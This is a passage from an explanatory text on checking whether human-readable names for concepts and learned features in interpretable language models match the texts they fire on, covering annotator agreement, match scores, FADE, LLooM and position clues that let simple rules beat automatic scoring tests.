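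Even so, some texts were hard to label. In one sentence that the model wrote as an example of envy, the speaker longs to wear another man's Olympic gold medal while the crowd cheers. The definition requires resentment or discontent at someone else's advantage, and it is unclear whether the speaker resents the winner. After measuring agreement, the researchers dropped the texts without a secure label, 37 of 397 for ambition and 29 of 500 for envy. Agreement on the remaining texts would look even better, so it matters whether a study measures agreement before or after removing such texts.

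### When annotators choose the name themselves

In a model that finds its concepts first and names them later, one can also ask people to supply the name. Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *PROXANN*, did this for topic models and similar methods that group texts. The task has three steps:

1. The annotator reads seven documents and 15 keywords from one group and writes a name for what they have in common.
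2. Seven further documents appear one at a time, and the annotator rates from 1 to 5 how well each fits that name. The documents range from ones that the model ties closely to the group to ones that it doesn't, and one has almost nothing to do with it.
3. The annotator ranks the same seven documents by how well they represent the name.

The researchers recruited at least four people per group online and removed careless ones. One of their checks was to slip an Amazon review of kitchen sponges into the ranking. They also had language models do the same steps. The documents were Wikipedia articles and summaries of bills in the US Congress, and the groups came from Mallet, a program for a topic model from 2003, and two newer methods, CTM and BERTopic. The table gives the average alpha among the human annotators, over eight groups for each method:

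| Documents | Method | Rating the fit | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Mallet | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Wikipedia | CTM | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Wikipedia | BERTopic | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Bills | Mallet | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Bills | CTM | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Bills | BERTopic | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Wikipedia | Reference clusters | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The last row is a check on the task, because low agreement could mean that either the groups or the instructions make no sense. The researchers built six groups from Wikipedia's existing category labels, such as "Media and Drama", which should be easy to recognise. Annotators agreed well on these, so the instructions are clear enough, and agreement on the other Wikipedia groups was probably lower because of the groups themselves. The bills have no such check, so low agreement there could also mean that the annotators knew little about legislation.

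Alpha varied a lot from one group to the next, with standard deviations between 0.10 and 0.30, so the figures don't prove that Mallet is the best method. Hoyle and colleagues advise against using alpha to compare models.

These numbers also measure something different from those of Nakamura and colleagues, because each annotator applied a name of their own. The names for one group of bills included "Individual Protection Laws" and "Proposed employee protections". A bill about credit card customers fits the first name but not the second, so two people could each apply their own name correctly and still disagree. Low agreement may mean that they saw different things in the group, or that they saw the same thing and applied it inconsistently. To find out which, the organiser can give one of these names to a new set of annotators and measure agreement again. If agreement rises sharply, people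 can apply the name, and the first annotators had trouble recognising what the group had in common.

### Finding the cause of disagreement

A low kappa doesn't reveal whose fault it is. The most useful precaution is to have the same people apply several names to the same texts, because the causes then leave different traces:

| Cause | Trace in the answers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear name | The same people agree about other names on the same texts | Rewrite the name or definition |
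| Hard texts | A few texts divide people, while the rest cause no trouble | Count these texts as undecided |
| Careless annotator | One person differs from everybody, even on easy texts | Replace the person |
| Different views | People form camps that hold after they have talked it over | Choose one view openly, or report both |

If three annotators label the same hundred reviews and get an alpha of 0.85 for "Cold food" but 0.35 for "Good service", the low agreement is probably due to the name rather than the annotators. The type of disagreement then shows whether the name is vague, ambiguous or compound.

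For two of their names, "climate security" and "fiscal policy", Nakamura and colleagues asked five specialists to judge the texts on which ten language models had agreed most and least. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts with the most model agreement and 60% of the time on those with the least. Since even specialists often disagreed on the second group, either those texts or the instructions must have allowed more than one answer.

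Paid crowd workers showed a different pattern with the same texts and instructions, agreeing 60% of the time on the easy texts and 66% on the hard ones. Borderline cases don't explain that much disagreement on easy texts. The workers had all passed attention checks, so they may have lacked background knowledge or practice more than effort. Either way, their answers provide little evidence about the name.

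The models were useful here for finding hard texts. In the seven tasks with the higher alphas, a larger set of 13 models agreed with a given person on about 89% of texts when the other two people agreed with each other, and on about 66% when those two disagreed. A builder can therefore run several models over a large collection and send people the texts on which the models disagree. This will miss an ambiguous name if all the models apply it the same way.

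Some studies can't separate the effects of annotators and texts because each pair of annotators reads different texts. In the Polish study, each pair had its own 40 articles. The first and third annotators agreed on 92.5% of theirs, the second and third on 95%, and the first and second on only 75%. These rates would be impossible if all three had read the same articles, because the first and second could differ only where at least one of them differed from the third, which is at most 7.5% + 5% = 12.5% of the time. The first and second may have agreed less because they got the hardest articles.

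Asking annotators how sure they are is of limited help. The Polish annotators disagreed on 15 of 120 articles, and in 11 of those both had given a confidence of at least 2. People who interpret a name differently often don't know that another reading exists. Asking for a short reason whenever the answers differ is more useful. For example, "I didn't notice the second paragraph" indicates a slip, "it doesn't say how long they waited" indicates missing information, and "a late bill isn't service" indicates a gap in the definition.

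Annotators can also be given an answer for texts that fit more than one name. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 students sort sentences from TED talks by whether they express a feeling, judge a person or evaluate a thing. The students could also answer "Ambiguous" if a sentence fit several of these categories, or "Uncertain". Agreement was low despite a semester of lessons. The categories are easy to confuse, because calling a performance brilliant also praises the performer. The students' language skills may also be part of the reason, since none was a native speaker of English.

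Differences of view are the hardest disagreements to deal with, because nobody has made a mistake. For example, if a review says that the waiter called a customer "darling", some readers will find that charming and others insulting, so they will disagree about whether the name "Disrespectful service" applies. Discussion may not change their minds. A definition can settle which view the model follows, but an explanation that uses the name will still mislead readers who hold the other view, unless they see the definition.

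### What definitions and examples change

A better definition can make annotators agree much more. One of the 14 names, "political content", was about whether advice to American leaders during Cold War crises dealt mainly with an adversary's politics or with military matters. The three authors had an alpha of about 0.27 with the original instructions. When they judged the same texts again with revised instructions, alpha rose to 0.64.

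Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to clearer definitions and rules. But the two sets of instructions they print have nearly the same definitions and rules, and the most visible addition is four sample texts, two political and two military. If the annotators used these versions, the examples may be the main cause. The same annotators also saw the same texts twice, and one of them had written the revised instructions. A fairer test would give the old instructions to one group of new annotators and the revised ones to another.

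Instructions can improve agreement only to a limited extent. The authors repeated the exercise with detailed instructions that other researchers had written for their own projects. For sorting sentences from party manifestos into economic policy, social policy or neither, the average alpha was 0.51 among the three authors and 0.45 among the six original experts. For nostalgia in manifestos, the averages were 0.55 and 0.56, respectively.

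A definition also changes what the name covers. The short instructions for "climate security" treat rising seas and threats to survival as borderline, while the longer version counts them if the speaker presents them as a direct threat that demands urgent action. Annotators will find the longer version easier to follow, but they may accept speeches they would have rejected before. If the concept already has scores, the builder has to check that the new definition still describes them.

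Annotation rules can go too far in pursuit of agreement. A rule like "say yes if the review contains the word 'slow'" would give a kappa of 1, but it would include reviews that mention slow-cooked lamb and leave out "we waited an hour". Telling annotators to answer "no" whenever they are unsure has a similar effect. Leaving some texts undecided and reporting a range is more honest. If a name clearly applies to 30 of 100 reviews and 15 others are debatable, the range is 30% to 45%.

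### Perfect agreement on the wrong name

These tests don't use the concept's own scores, so a name can pass all of them and still be wrong. Suppose Anna and Ben both decide that the same 20 of 100 reviews complain about slow service, so their kappa is 1. But the concept fires on 25 reviews that complain about prices, and only five of those mention slow service.

Hoyle and colleagues found milder cases of this in real models. Their annotators generally agreed more with each other than with the model's scores. For several BERTopic groups, documents that people thought fitted better tended to have lower scores. One reason is that BERTopic puts each document mainly in one group, so a document that belongs in two can get a low score in one of them. Mallet sometimes did the opposite and assigned a document entirely to a group that fitted it poorly, because no other group fitted better.

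Such mismatches between annotators and the model's scores are easier to interpret when the annotators agree with each other, because the fault is then probably in the model or in the match between the name and the concept. When the annotators also disagree with each other, any of them or the model could be wrong.

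## Checking a name against the texts its concept fires on

Once annotators agree on which reviews "Complains about slow service" describes, the builder can compare their answers with the concept's scores. This comparison tests whether the name describes the texts on which the concept fires, and whether the concept fires on the texts that the name describes. A name can do well on one test and badly on the other, and the usual match scores may not show the difference.

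### How a high score can go with a poor match

Suppose a concept fires on 200 of 10,000 reviews, and its name fits 75% of those 200 and 3% of the rest.

| | Name fits | Name doesn't fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept fires | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Concept doesn't fire | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |

A common match score is balanced accuracy. It averages the share of firing texts that the name fits and the share of non-firing texts that it doesn't fit:

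(0.75 + 0.97) / 2 = 0.86

The concept fires on only 150 of the 444 reviews that its name fits, or 34%, even though its score of 0.86 is well above the 0.5 that guessing would give. When the model lowers a rating because this concept fired, the name fits the review three times out of four. But a restaurant owner who assumes the model takes slow service into account will be wrong about two-thirds of the reviews that complain about it.

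Balanced accuracy misses this because it gives both groups equal weight, although one is 49 times as large as the other. Let f be the share of all texts on which the concept fires, a the share of firing texts that the name fits, and b the share of non-firing texts that it fits. The concept then fires on

fa / (fa + (1 − f)b)

of the texts that the name describes. With a = 0.75 and b = 0.03, this is 34% for a concept that fires on 2% of texts and 96% for one that fires on half of them. Balanced accuracy is 0.86 in both cases.

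A test on 100 firing and 100 non-firing reviews is misleading in the same way. The name would fit about 78 of the 200 reviews, and the concept would fire on 75 of those 78. To get the true share, the builder has to scale each count up to the size of its group.

Plain accuracy is even less useful. The name and the concept agree on 96.6% of the reviews, but a name that fits none of them, such as "written in Latin", would score 98%.

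Many researchers report precision and recall instead, but the two values swap depending on what counts as the prediction. Precision is 34% and recall is 75% if the name predicts where the concept fires, and the reverse if the concept predicts where the name applies. Writing "75% of firing texts fit the name" avoids this confusion.

Reading the mismatches can help explain them. If most of the 294 missed reviews are about a late bill, the concept probably concerns waiting for food, and a narrower name would fix the problem. If they are ordinary complaints about slow food, no narrower name will help. The scorer is missing them if the model started with the name, but a feature that was named afterwards may respond only to certain wordings, such as "waited an hour".

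### Weak firing counts too

People often check a name against the texts on which the concept fires most strongly. In the example, the 200 firing reviews might look like this:

| Firing reviews, strongest first | Name fits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 21 to 100 | 70 | 88% |
| 101 to 200 | 60 | 60% |

Anyone who reads only the top 20 texts will think the name is perfect. The problem is worse when a language model wrote the name from those same 20 texts. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that names based only on the strongest examples are concise but often incomplete, and that names based on a wider range of examples cover more of what the feature responds to.

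A better method is to draw some texts from each band and weight the results by the size of the band. With 20 reviews from each band, the simple average of the three shares would be about 83%. Weighting the shares by the band sizes of 20, 80 and 100 brings the average back to 75%.

The threshold matters for the same reason. If the builder raises it so that only the strongest 100 reviews count as firing, the name fits 90% of them instead of 75%. But the concept now fires on only 90 of the 444 reviews that the name describes, or 20%. Raising the threshold can make almost any name look better if the builder reports only the share of firing reviews that the name fits.

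### Choosing texts on which the concept doesn't fire

Randomly chosen reviews on which the concept doesn't fire are too easy a test. Most of them praise the pasta or complain about the bill, so the names "Complains about slow service", "Complains about service" and "Mentions waiting" would each correctly exclude nearly all of them. To tell these names apart, the builder needs near misses, such as complaints about a rude waiter. A word search will find some, and an embedding model will find others that use different words.

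Similar texts are good for choosing between names, but the builder can't estimate b from them alone, because the name fits them far more often than it fits the average review. One solution is to divide the non-firing reviews into two groups, judge a random sample from each, and scale up the results. Suppose 800 of the 9,800 non-firing reviews contain words like "slow" or "wait", and the name fits 240 of these and 54 of the other 9,000. If the builder judges 100 reviews from each group, the estimate of the 294 missed reviews has a standard error of about 80, compared with about 120 for 200 reviews drawn at random from all 9,800.

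Small samples are a serious problem here because a small error in b affects thousands of texts. If the name fits 3 of 100 random non-firing reviews, the true share could easily be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, so the concept could fire on anywhere from 15% to 71% of the reviews that the name describes. If the name fits 30 of 1,000, the second range narrows to between 26% and 43%.

The judge's mistakes can distort the result similarly. Suppose the name fits only 1% of the non-firing reviews, but an LLM judge also marks 2% of the others as fitting. The judge will then mark about 3% in total, and the builder will calculate 34% when the true figure is about 60%. It is therefore worth having people recheck the non-firing reviews that the judge marked as fitting, which number only about 30 in a sample of 1,000.

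### Detection, fuzzing and simulation

Researchers who study learned features have too many names to check by hand, so they usually ask a language model to predict from each name where the feature fires. They do this in three main ways.

In detection, an LLM judge gets the name and a shuffled set of whole texts, only some of which the feature fires on. The judge picks the texts the name applies to, and the researchers compare its picks with the feature's scores. Detection automates the table at the start of this section, so the same advice about sampling applies.

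Fuzzing works on single words, so it needs a score for each word. The judge sees texts with some words marked, either the words on which the feature fires or different ones, and has to say whether the marked words match the name. In "We waited an hour for a lovely steak", a slow-service feature fires on "waited an hour", and a false marking might be "lovely steak". Fuzzing can expose a name like "unhappy diners", which may do well in detection because people who complain about waiting are usually unhappy. The name doesn't explain why the feature fires on "waited an hour" but not on "overpriced" in the same review.

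Simulation asks for more detail. A language model reads the name and a text and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each word, often from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Here is an invented example:

| | The | waiter | took | forty | minutes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual values | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 10 | |
| Predicted from "slow service" | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0.98 |
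| Predicted from "waiters" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.54 |

Feldhus and Kopf list simulation as the most widespread automatic method. In the 2023 study that introduced it, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL scored 0.8 or more. The low scores may mean that the names were poor, that the neurons responded to too many things for any short name to fit, or that the simulating model was bad at predicting numbers. Feldhus and Kopf add that a high score is ambiguous too, because it may reflect the simulating model's skill at spotting patterns.

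A name can also have a high simulation score when its feature is mixed. Puri and colleagues studied published names for features of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. The tenth of names with the best simulation scores described what made their features fire only slightly better than the rest did, and their features fired more often on unrelated texts. This is probably because a name can score well by covering a feature's main subject, even if the feature has others.

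Detection usually suits a text concept bottleneck model, since each concept has one score per text. But in a model like the restaurant classifier, a language model has already scored the reviews using the concept's entry. If a similar model does the detection with the same entry, the test mostly shows that the two models apply it similarly, so people have to do at least some of the judging.

### Is the name or the concept at fault?

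FADE, the method that Puri and colleagues developed, uses several scores to separate faults in the name from faults in the feature. Three of them concern the match between the name and the texts. (A fourth, faithfulness, measures whether changing a feature changes what a model writes, which matters less for a classifier whose weights anyone can read.)

Clarity tests whether the name is precise enough to produce texts that make the feature fire. A language model writes new texts from the name alone, and the researchers record how strongly the feature responds to them. They then pair each new text with ordinary texts and calculate

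G = |2P − 1|

where P is the share of pairs in which the new text has the higher score. If it wins 90% of the pairs, G is 0.8. If it wins half of them, G is 0.

To measure responsiveness, the researchers draw 500 real texts, 50 from those on which the concept fires most strongly and 450 evenly from four bands that cover the whole range of firing strength. An LLM judge rates each text 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. The researchers then drop the 1s and compare the 2s with the 0s using the same formula.

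Purity uses the same ratings but gives more weight to the top of the ranking. The researchers sort the texts from strongest to weakest and go down the list. At each text that fits the name, they record the share of texts so far that fit. Purity is the average of these shares. If the fitting texts are in places 1, 2 and 5, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.6, so purity is 0.87.

Responsiveness and purity can differ greatly when few texts fit the name. Imagine two rankings of 1,000 texts:

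| Where the fitting texts are | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Ten in all, in places 11 to 20, below ten unrelated texts | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Ten in the top ten places, and 90 more spread evenly over the rest | 0.09 | 0.22 |

Purity is low in both rankings, but responsiveness distinguishes them. Purity is low in the upper row because the feature fires on texts that the name doesn't describe, and in the lower row because the name describes many texts on which the feature barely fires.

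The examples that Puri and colleagues give, together with the definitions, suggest the following readings:

| Scores | Example | Probable fault |
|---|---|---|
| Only clarity is low | "Belt", for a feature that responds to having something "under one's belt" | The name is imprecise |
| Responsiveness and purity are low | A name that is far too broad | The name |
| Only purity is low | A name that catches the main subject of a feature with several | The concept is mixed, or the name is too narrow |
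| Clarity and purity are low | "Each", for a feature that also responds to many unrelated words | The concept is mixed |
| All three are low | A name that has nothing to do with the feature | The name, or a feature without any clear pattern |

Puri and colleagues take low purity alone as a sign of a mixed feature, but a name that is too narrow can produce the same scores. If a concept covers all complaints about service but is named "slow service", new texts about slow service will make it fire, while many of the texts that activate it most strongly will be about rude waiters. Reading those texts shows whether the feature is mixed or the name is too narrow. If they have something in common with the slow-service texts, a broader name can cover both.

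The "belt" example shows why similar non-firing texts matter. The name scored high on responsiveness and purity because the judge saw a belt in the texts that contained the idiom, and presumably few of the other sampled texts were about ordinary belts. Clarity was low because a language model told to write about belts wrote about ordinary ones, which the concept doesn't fire on. Searching existing texts for the word "belt" would have found the same fault without generating new ones.

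FADE also leaves out the hardest cases, those in which the concept is only partly present. In the researchers' GPT-4o ratings, the concept was clearly present in 19,716 cases and partly present in 24,766. Dropping the partial cases therefore removes more than half of those rated as showing the concept at all. A name can then score well even if it is too vague for anyone to say where it stops applying.

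The formula for G needs two changes to work on scores of −1, 0 and +1. As written, it counts a tie as a loss, so a concept that scores 0 on every text would have P = 0 and a perfect G of 1. Counting ties as half a win fixes this. The formula also ignores direction, which makes sense for neurons that signal something by becoming less active. But a concept named "praises the food" has the wrong name if its score falls whenever someone praises the food. Removing the absolute value makes G negative in such cases.

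In tests by Puri and colleagues, clarity was often the weakest of the three measures. Published names for a set of 16,000 sparse autoencoder features averaged 0.43 for clarity, 0.67 for responsiveness and 0.60 for purity. Names from the researchers' method averaged 0.57, 0.78 and 0.69, but they had used FADE to improve the prompts used to generate those names, so the comparison favours their method. All these averages were lower for a set of 65,000 features. The researchers suspect that larger sets split subjects more finely, which makes the right name harder to find.

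GPT-4o mini produced the ratings, which the researchers compared with GPT-4o's but not with people's. The two models agreed on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated 0 and 79% of those it rated 2.

### Choosing the right name for a text

Ying and colleagues instead tested names by giving people two tasks, with the right answers taken from their topic model of posts by US senators. In this model, each post can belong to several topics.

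In the label intrusion task, a worker reads a post and four topic names. Three names belong to the topics the model associates most strongly with the post, and the worker has to find the fourth, which belongs to another topic. In the optimal label task, only one of the four names belongs to the post's main topic, and the worker has to find the name that fits best. Guessing would be right 25% of the time in both tasks.

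The researchers compared two sets of names for the same ten topics in domestic policy. The "careful" names were their own, based on posts as well as word lists, and the "cursory" names were their assistants', based on word lists alone. Workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk did 500 tasks for each combination of task and names, and then the researchers ran each set again. These are the results when the wrong names came from the same area of policy, and when they came from military and international topics:

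| Task | Wrong names | Careful names | Cursory names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label intrusion | Similar | 70.3% | 49.0% |
| Label intrusion | Dissimilar | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Optimal label | All similar | 78.8% | 71.7% |
| Optimal label | All dissimilar | 96.4% | 91.8% |

The careful names were ahead by 21 percentage points with a similar intruder but had no advantage with a dissimilar one. Even when the other names are crude, it is easy to see that "Terrorism" doesn't belong with a post about student loans. A builder who had tested only with dissimilar intruders would have concluded that reading the posts didn't improve the names.

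Part of the careful names' advantage may come from their form. Seven of the ten join terms with a slash, as in "Healthcare/Reproductive Rights" or "Deficits/Debt/Budget", and none of the cursory names does. A worker can match a post to either half of a compound name, so the name has more chances to fit. These tasks penalise a name for covering too much only when the extra part fits a post for which the name is a wrong answer.

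A wrong answer doesn't always mean that a name is bad. In label intrusion, the model's third-strongest topic may barely appear in the post, so a worker could reasonably pick it as the intruder. How well a name does also depends on the other names in the list. The cursory list contained "Healthcare", "Planned Parenthood" and "Prescription Medicine", all of which could fit a post about the cost of contraceptives. If a list of restaurant concepts had both "Ambience" and "Atmosphere", each name would do badly because of the other, so it makes sense to remove duplicates before running these tasks.

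Ying and colleagues chose topics that they all considered coherent, so names for a typical topic might do worse. They also warn against fixed pass marks, because harder texts lower the scores even if the names are good. They consider even a score of 70% worrying if a study depends on fine distinctions between topics. They advise using similar wrong names when such distinctions matter, and accepting an easier test when the claim concerns only broad areas.

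For a concept bottleneck model, each task could show a review with three names whose concepts fire on it and one whose concept doesn't. Label intrusion suits reviews on which several concepts fire, and optimal label suits models that put each text mainly in one group. Ying and colleagues paid between $20 and $60 for a run of 500 tasks. The tasks are better for testing names than for inventing them, because workers who see one post at a time tend to prefer a name specific to that post, even when the topic is much broader.

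### When a language model scores the texts from the name

When a model starts with a concept's name and then scores texts for it, checking the name against the texts means checking the scorer. The most direct evidence for a text concept bottleneck model comes from Ludan and colleagues, who compared GPT-4's scores with students' scores. The median correlation was 0.81 for restaurant reviews and 0.32 for fake news.

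For restaurants, the average correlation was 0.76, somewhat below the median, so a few concepts did much worse than the rest. For fake news, the average was 0.31, about the same as the median of 0.32, so removing "Fact Checking" alone would not have fixed that list. Several of its names required judgments that the text didn't support. Such names need a question that a reader can answer from the text. For example, anyone can check whether an article "names a source for its main claim", although this is less ambitious than "Fact Checking".

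In this model, a concept got a score of 0 if the program couldn't process the format of GPT-4's answer, the same score it got if a review didn't mention the subject. A builder should count these failures separately so that they aren't mistaken for texts that the concept missed.

In *Concept Induction*, Lam, Teoh and colleagues (2024) ran a similar check on LLooM, a tool that finds concepts in a collection of texts. Each LLooM concept has a name, such as "Advocacy", and a question, such as "Does the text example advocate for a cause or issue?" GPT-3.5 answers the question for each text on a five-point scale, and the concept fires only if the answer is "strongly agree". The researchers took four concepts, ranging from rare to common, from each of four collections and judged 100 texts per concept themselves.

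For the four concepts from a collection of political posts, two members of the team judged every text. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.64, and kappa between LLooM and each of them was 0.63 and 0.645. The average conceals a difference between concepts:

| Concept | Between the two people | LLooM and each person |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | 0.60 | 0.74 and 0.78 |
| Event | 0.57 | 0.69 and 0.57 |
| Political party positions | 0.67 | 0.63 and 0.70 |
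| Social justice focus | 0.64 | 0.46 and 0.53 |

LLooM applied "Advocacy" very consistently, but for "Social justice focus" it agreed with each annotator less than they agreed with each other. When a concept fired on a political post, the human judge agreed 95% of the time, compared with between 59% and 65% for the other three collections, which only one person judged. The evidence that LLooM matches human annotators therefore comes from the collection on which it made the fewest false alarms.

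Across all 16 concepts, LLooM's accuracy was 0.91. Of the texts on which a concept fired, 70% fitted its name, and the concepts fired on 59% of the texts that fitted their names. Easy texts raised the accuracy considerably. Lam and colleagues wanted 50 firing and 50 non-firing texts for each concept, but when a concept was too rare, they filled the sample with non-firing texts. If every sample had been evenly split, the 30% false alarms among firing texts would have limited accuracy to 0.85. The 59% is probably too high as well, for the reason given in the slow-service example. Firing texts were much more common in the samples than in the collections, so the texts that LLooM missed were underrepresented.

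LLooM tended to accept borderline texts as matches, such as a post thanking Democrats in Pennsylvania who had knocked on doors and donated, which the human judge did not count as advocacy. It also missed texts that required background knowledge. The human judge counted a politician's promise to get resources for Head Start as advocacy, knowing that Head Start is a programme for young children from poor families. Newer models than GPT-3.5 would probably recognise Head Start, but better knowledge won't settle whether thanking volunteers is advocacy, because the concept's question doesn't specify this.

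The recent paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports a much larger test. The company Guide Labs built a library of 33,732 labels, nearly all of them named concepts about the content of texts, and trained a model to assign them to passages. An LLM judge then rated 4.93 million of these assignments from 1 to 5, on passages that the model hadn't seen in training. The average rating was 2.94, compared with 3.50 for the concepts originally derived from language-model tags. The average was at least 2 for 95.5% of the passages, but a 2 means only that the concept is minimally present.

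The judge rated only the concepts that the model assigned, so these ratings don't measure how many passages about slow service the model failed to mark. The training data has a similar gap, because a concept not recorded for a passage may be absent or may have been overlooked. Human raters checked the original tags and concepts for only 50 passages.

Guide Labs also tested some of the names with people. For each concept c, it listed the words w with the highest lift,

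lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

which is how much more common a word is in the concept's passages than in all passages. If "waited" appears in 12% of the passages for a concept and 1.5% of all passages, its lift is 8. Nine people first saw only these lists, for 100 concepts, and wrote names of their own. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and mostly noise in 17%.

For 34 of the concepts, eight people then rated how well several names fitted each word list, without knowing where the names came from:

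| Source of the name | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| Concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| Neighbouring concept in a subject classification | 2.08 |

The similar wrong names make this a fairly demanding test, and the language model's names did well. But the raters judged word lists without seeing the passages. In the senators' posts, names that came from word lists alone were the ones that failed when workers had to tell similar topics apart. The people who wrote names for Guide Labs also saw only the lists, while the language model had seen tags based on the passages, so the human names may not be a strong standard. A more informative test would show raters passages to which the model had assigned the concept, mixed with similar passages to which it hadn't.

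## Testing whether a match score depends on the name

A name can get a high match score because of how the builder chose the test texts. Take the slow-service concept that fires on 200 of 10,000 reviews, and suppose that 90% of those 200 reviews have one or two stars, compared with 18% of the rest. A rule that says yes to every review with one or two stars, without ever reading the name, has a balanced accuracy of

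(0.90 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.86

which is exactly what "Complains about slow service" scored. An LLM judge that mostly picks out unhappy reviews would do about as well with the name "Complains about prices". So a score of 0.86 means little until the builder knows what the same test gives without the right name.

### Swapping in another concept's name

The simplest control keeps the judge and the texts but replaces the name with that of another concept. If the score depends on the name, balanced accuracy should fall to about 0.5 and a correlation to about 0. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) applied this control to 50 features of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The judge was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. It classified short passages by whether they contained what the name describes. Its balanced accuracy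 was 0.803 with the right names and 0.504 with shuffled ones, so nearly all of the accuracy above chance came from the names.

A random name is easy to beat because it is usually unrelated to the concept, just as a dissimilar intruder is easy to spot. Suppose a concept scores 0.86 with its original name, "slow service", 0.50 when the name is swapped for "ample parking", and 0.80 when it is swapped for "rude service". The drop to 0.50 shows that the judge uses the name. The much smaller drop to 0.80 shows that most of the score comes from complaints about service in general, and very little from slowness. A swapped name can also legitimately score above 0.5 when the two concepts tend to occur together. For example, diners who wait a long time often get cold food.

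The opposite control changes a name's wording but keeps its meaning, which should leave the score unchanged. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, paraphrased the names of features from two language models and measured how stable each feature's score was, on a scale where 1 means that all the variation comes from lasting differences between features. Stability for the two models was 0.82 and 0.93 with detection, 0.86 and 0.93 with simulation, and only 0.24 and 0.27 with fuzzing. A difference between two names' fuzzing scores may therefore reflect their phrasing rather than their meaning.

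### Scoring a rule that never reads the name

Swapping names shows whether a judge uses them, but not how much of its score is achievable without them. Chen trained a small model to predict where features fire from the name and the text. The same kind of model trained without names reached 83% of the first model's score (0.438 against 0.526). Blanking the names given to the first model overstated their contribution, since it kept only 12% of its score, probably because it wasn't trained on blank names.

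In the main part of the study, Chen looks for rules that use neither the name nor the text. Chen took 500 random GPT-2 small features from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes feature names and stores automatic scoring results. The stored tests are fuzzing tests, with marks on single tokens (words or pieces of words). Each feature typically has 20 firing snippets and five non-firing ones.

Neuronpedia cuts each firing snippet to 17 tokens around the token where the feature fires most strongly, so in 91.3% of them the peak is on the ninth token, which is the centre. The marks in a firing snippet show where the feature fires, so they nearly always include the centre token. In the non-firing snippets, a program places the marks and almost never marks the centre token. Classifying a snippet as firing whenever its centre token is marked is therefore nearly always correct.

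Counting the marks works almost as well, because non-firing snippets have 3.6 on average and firing ones 1.9. Chen found similar giveaways in other test sets:

| Test | Rule | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 small | Yes if the centre token is marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 small | Decide by the number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, Gemma 2 2B | Decide by the number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
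| Simulation, GPT-2 XL | Predict firing throughout the first five texts | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The fuzzing scores are balanced accuracies and the simulation scores are correlations. The Gemma result covers only 12 features. The last rule works because OpenAI's published files list each neuron's five strongest texts first. GPT-4, which did the simulation, never saw that order, and Chen thought of the rule only after looking at the data. The result still shows that a simulation score can come from information about which texts a neuron fires on, without any information about which words it responds to.

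The score of such a rule is easy to calculate. If a clue appears in a share p of the firing items and a share q of the others, saying yes whenever it appears gives a balanced accuracy of

½ (1 + p − q)

Delphi, an open-source scoring tool, marks one position in every non-firing item but in only 4.3% of firing items. The clue is therefore a missing mark at that position, with p = 0.957 and q = 0, and the rule scores about 0.98. The rule would score 0.5 if the clue were equally common in both groups, so the fix is to place the marks in non-firing items the way they fall in firing ones. Chen worked out this fix but did not build a test with it.

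Chen built a test without the position clue by cutting 64-token windows from ordinary web text, so that the peak could be anywhere in the window. Predicting that every feature fires at one fixed position gave a correlation of 0.015 at best. Jev's simulation scores over 49 features averaged 0.331 with the true names and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and the true name did better for 46 of the 49. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the true names and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Language models can therefore predict where a feature fires from its name, even without a position clue.

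The centre rule's score of 0.979 should be treated with some caution because Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens had marks. Chen reconstructed the marks from the program's code and had to infer which version the website had used. If the marks in non-firing snippets had been at random positions instead, the centre rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models in only 523 of 1,001 runs. The rule that counts marks doesn't depend on this guess.

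Chen also did not show that the language models used the clue. Among the first 50 features, the centre rule gives the wrong answer on only 16 snippets for each of three models, and the models got 14 or 15 of these right. This is a good sign, but 16 snippets are too few to settle the matter. The models also tended to score higher on features for which counting marks works well, which could mean that they use the number of marks or that some features are easier.

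The study also did not show that the clue changes which features rank highest. Jev's scores averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's snippets and 0.331 on the natural windows, but the two rankings of features had a correlation of 0.73. The snippets and windows also differ in length and in their mix of texts, so the clue may not explain the whole drop. With one scorer and 49 features, the test could also have missed a partial change in the ranking. The study does show that a score of 0.84 on such items is not evidence for a name by itself, since a rule can score higher without reading the name. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule's score next to every match score.

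### Making the name broader or narrower

A slightly wrong name should score lower than the right one, but whether it does depends partly on the scoring formula. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 formulas by altering the set of texts or images that a correct name describes. In the missing labels test, they randomly removed half of the set, which imitates a name that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added random texts or images until the set was twice as large, which imitates a name that is too broad.

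Suppose the slow-service concept fires on 200 of 10,000 reviews and a name describes exactly those 200. The scores change as follows if the name describes 200 further reviews, or only 100 of the original ones:

| Score | Right name | Too broad | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firing reviews that the name describes | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Share of described reviews on which the concept fires | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
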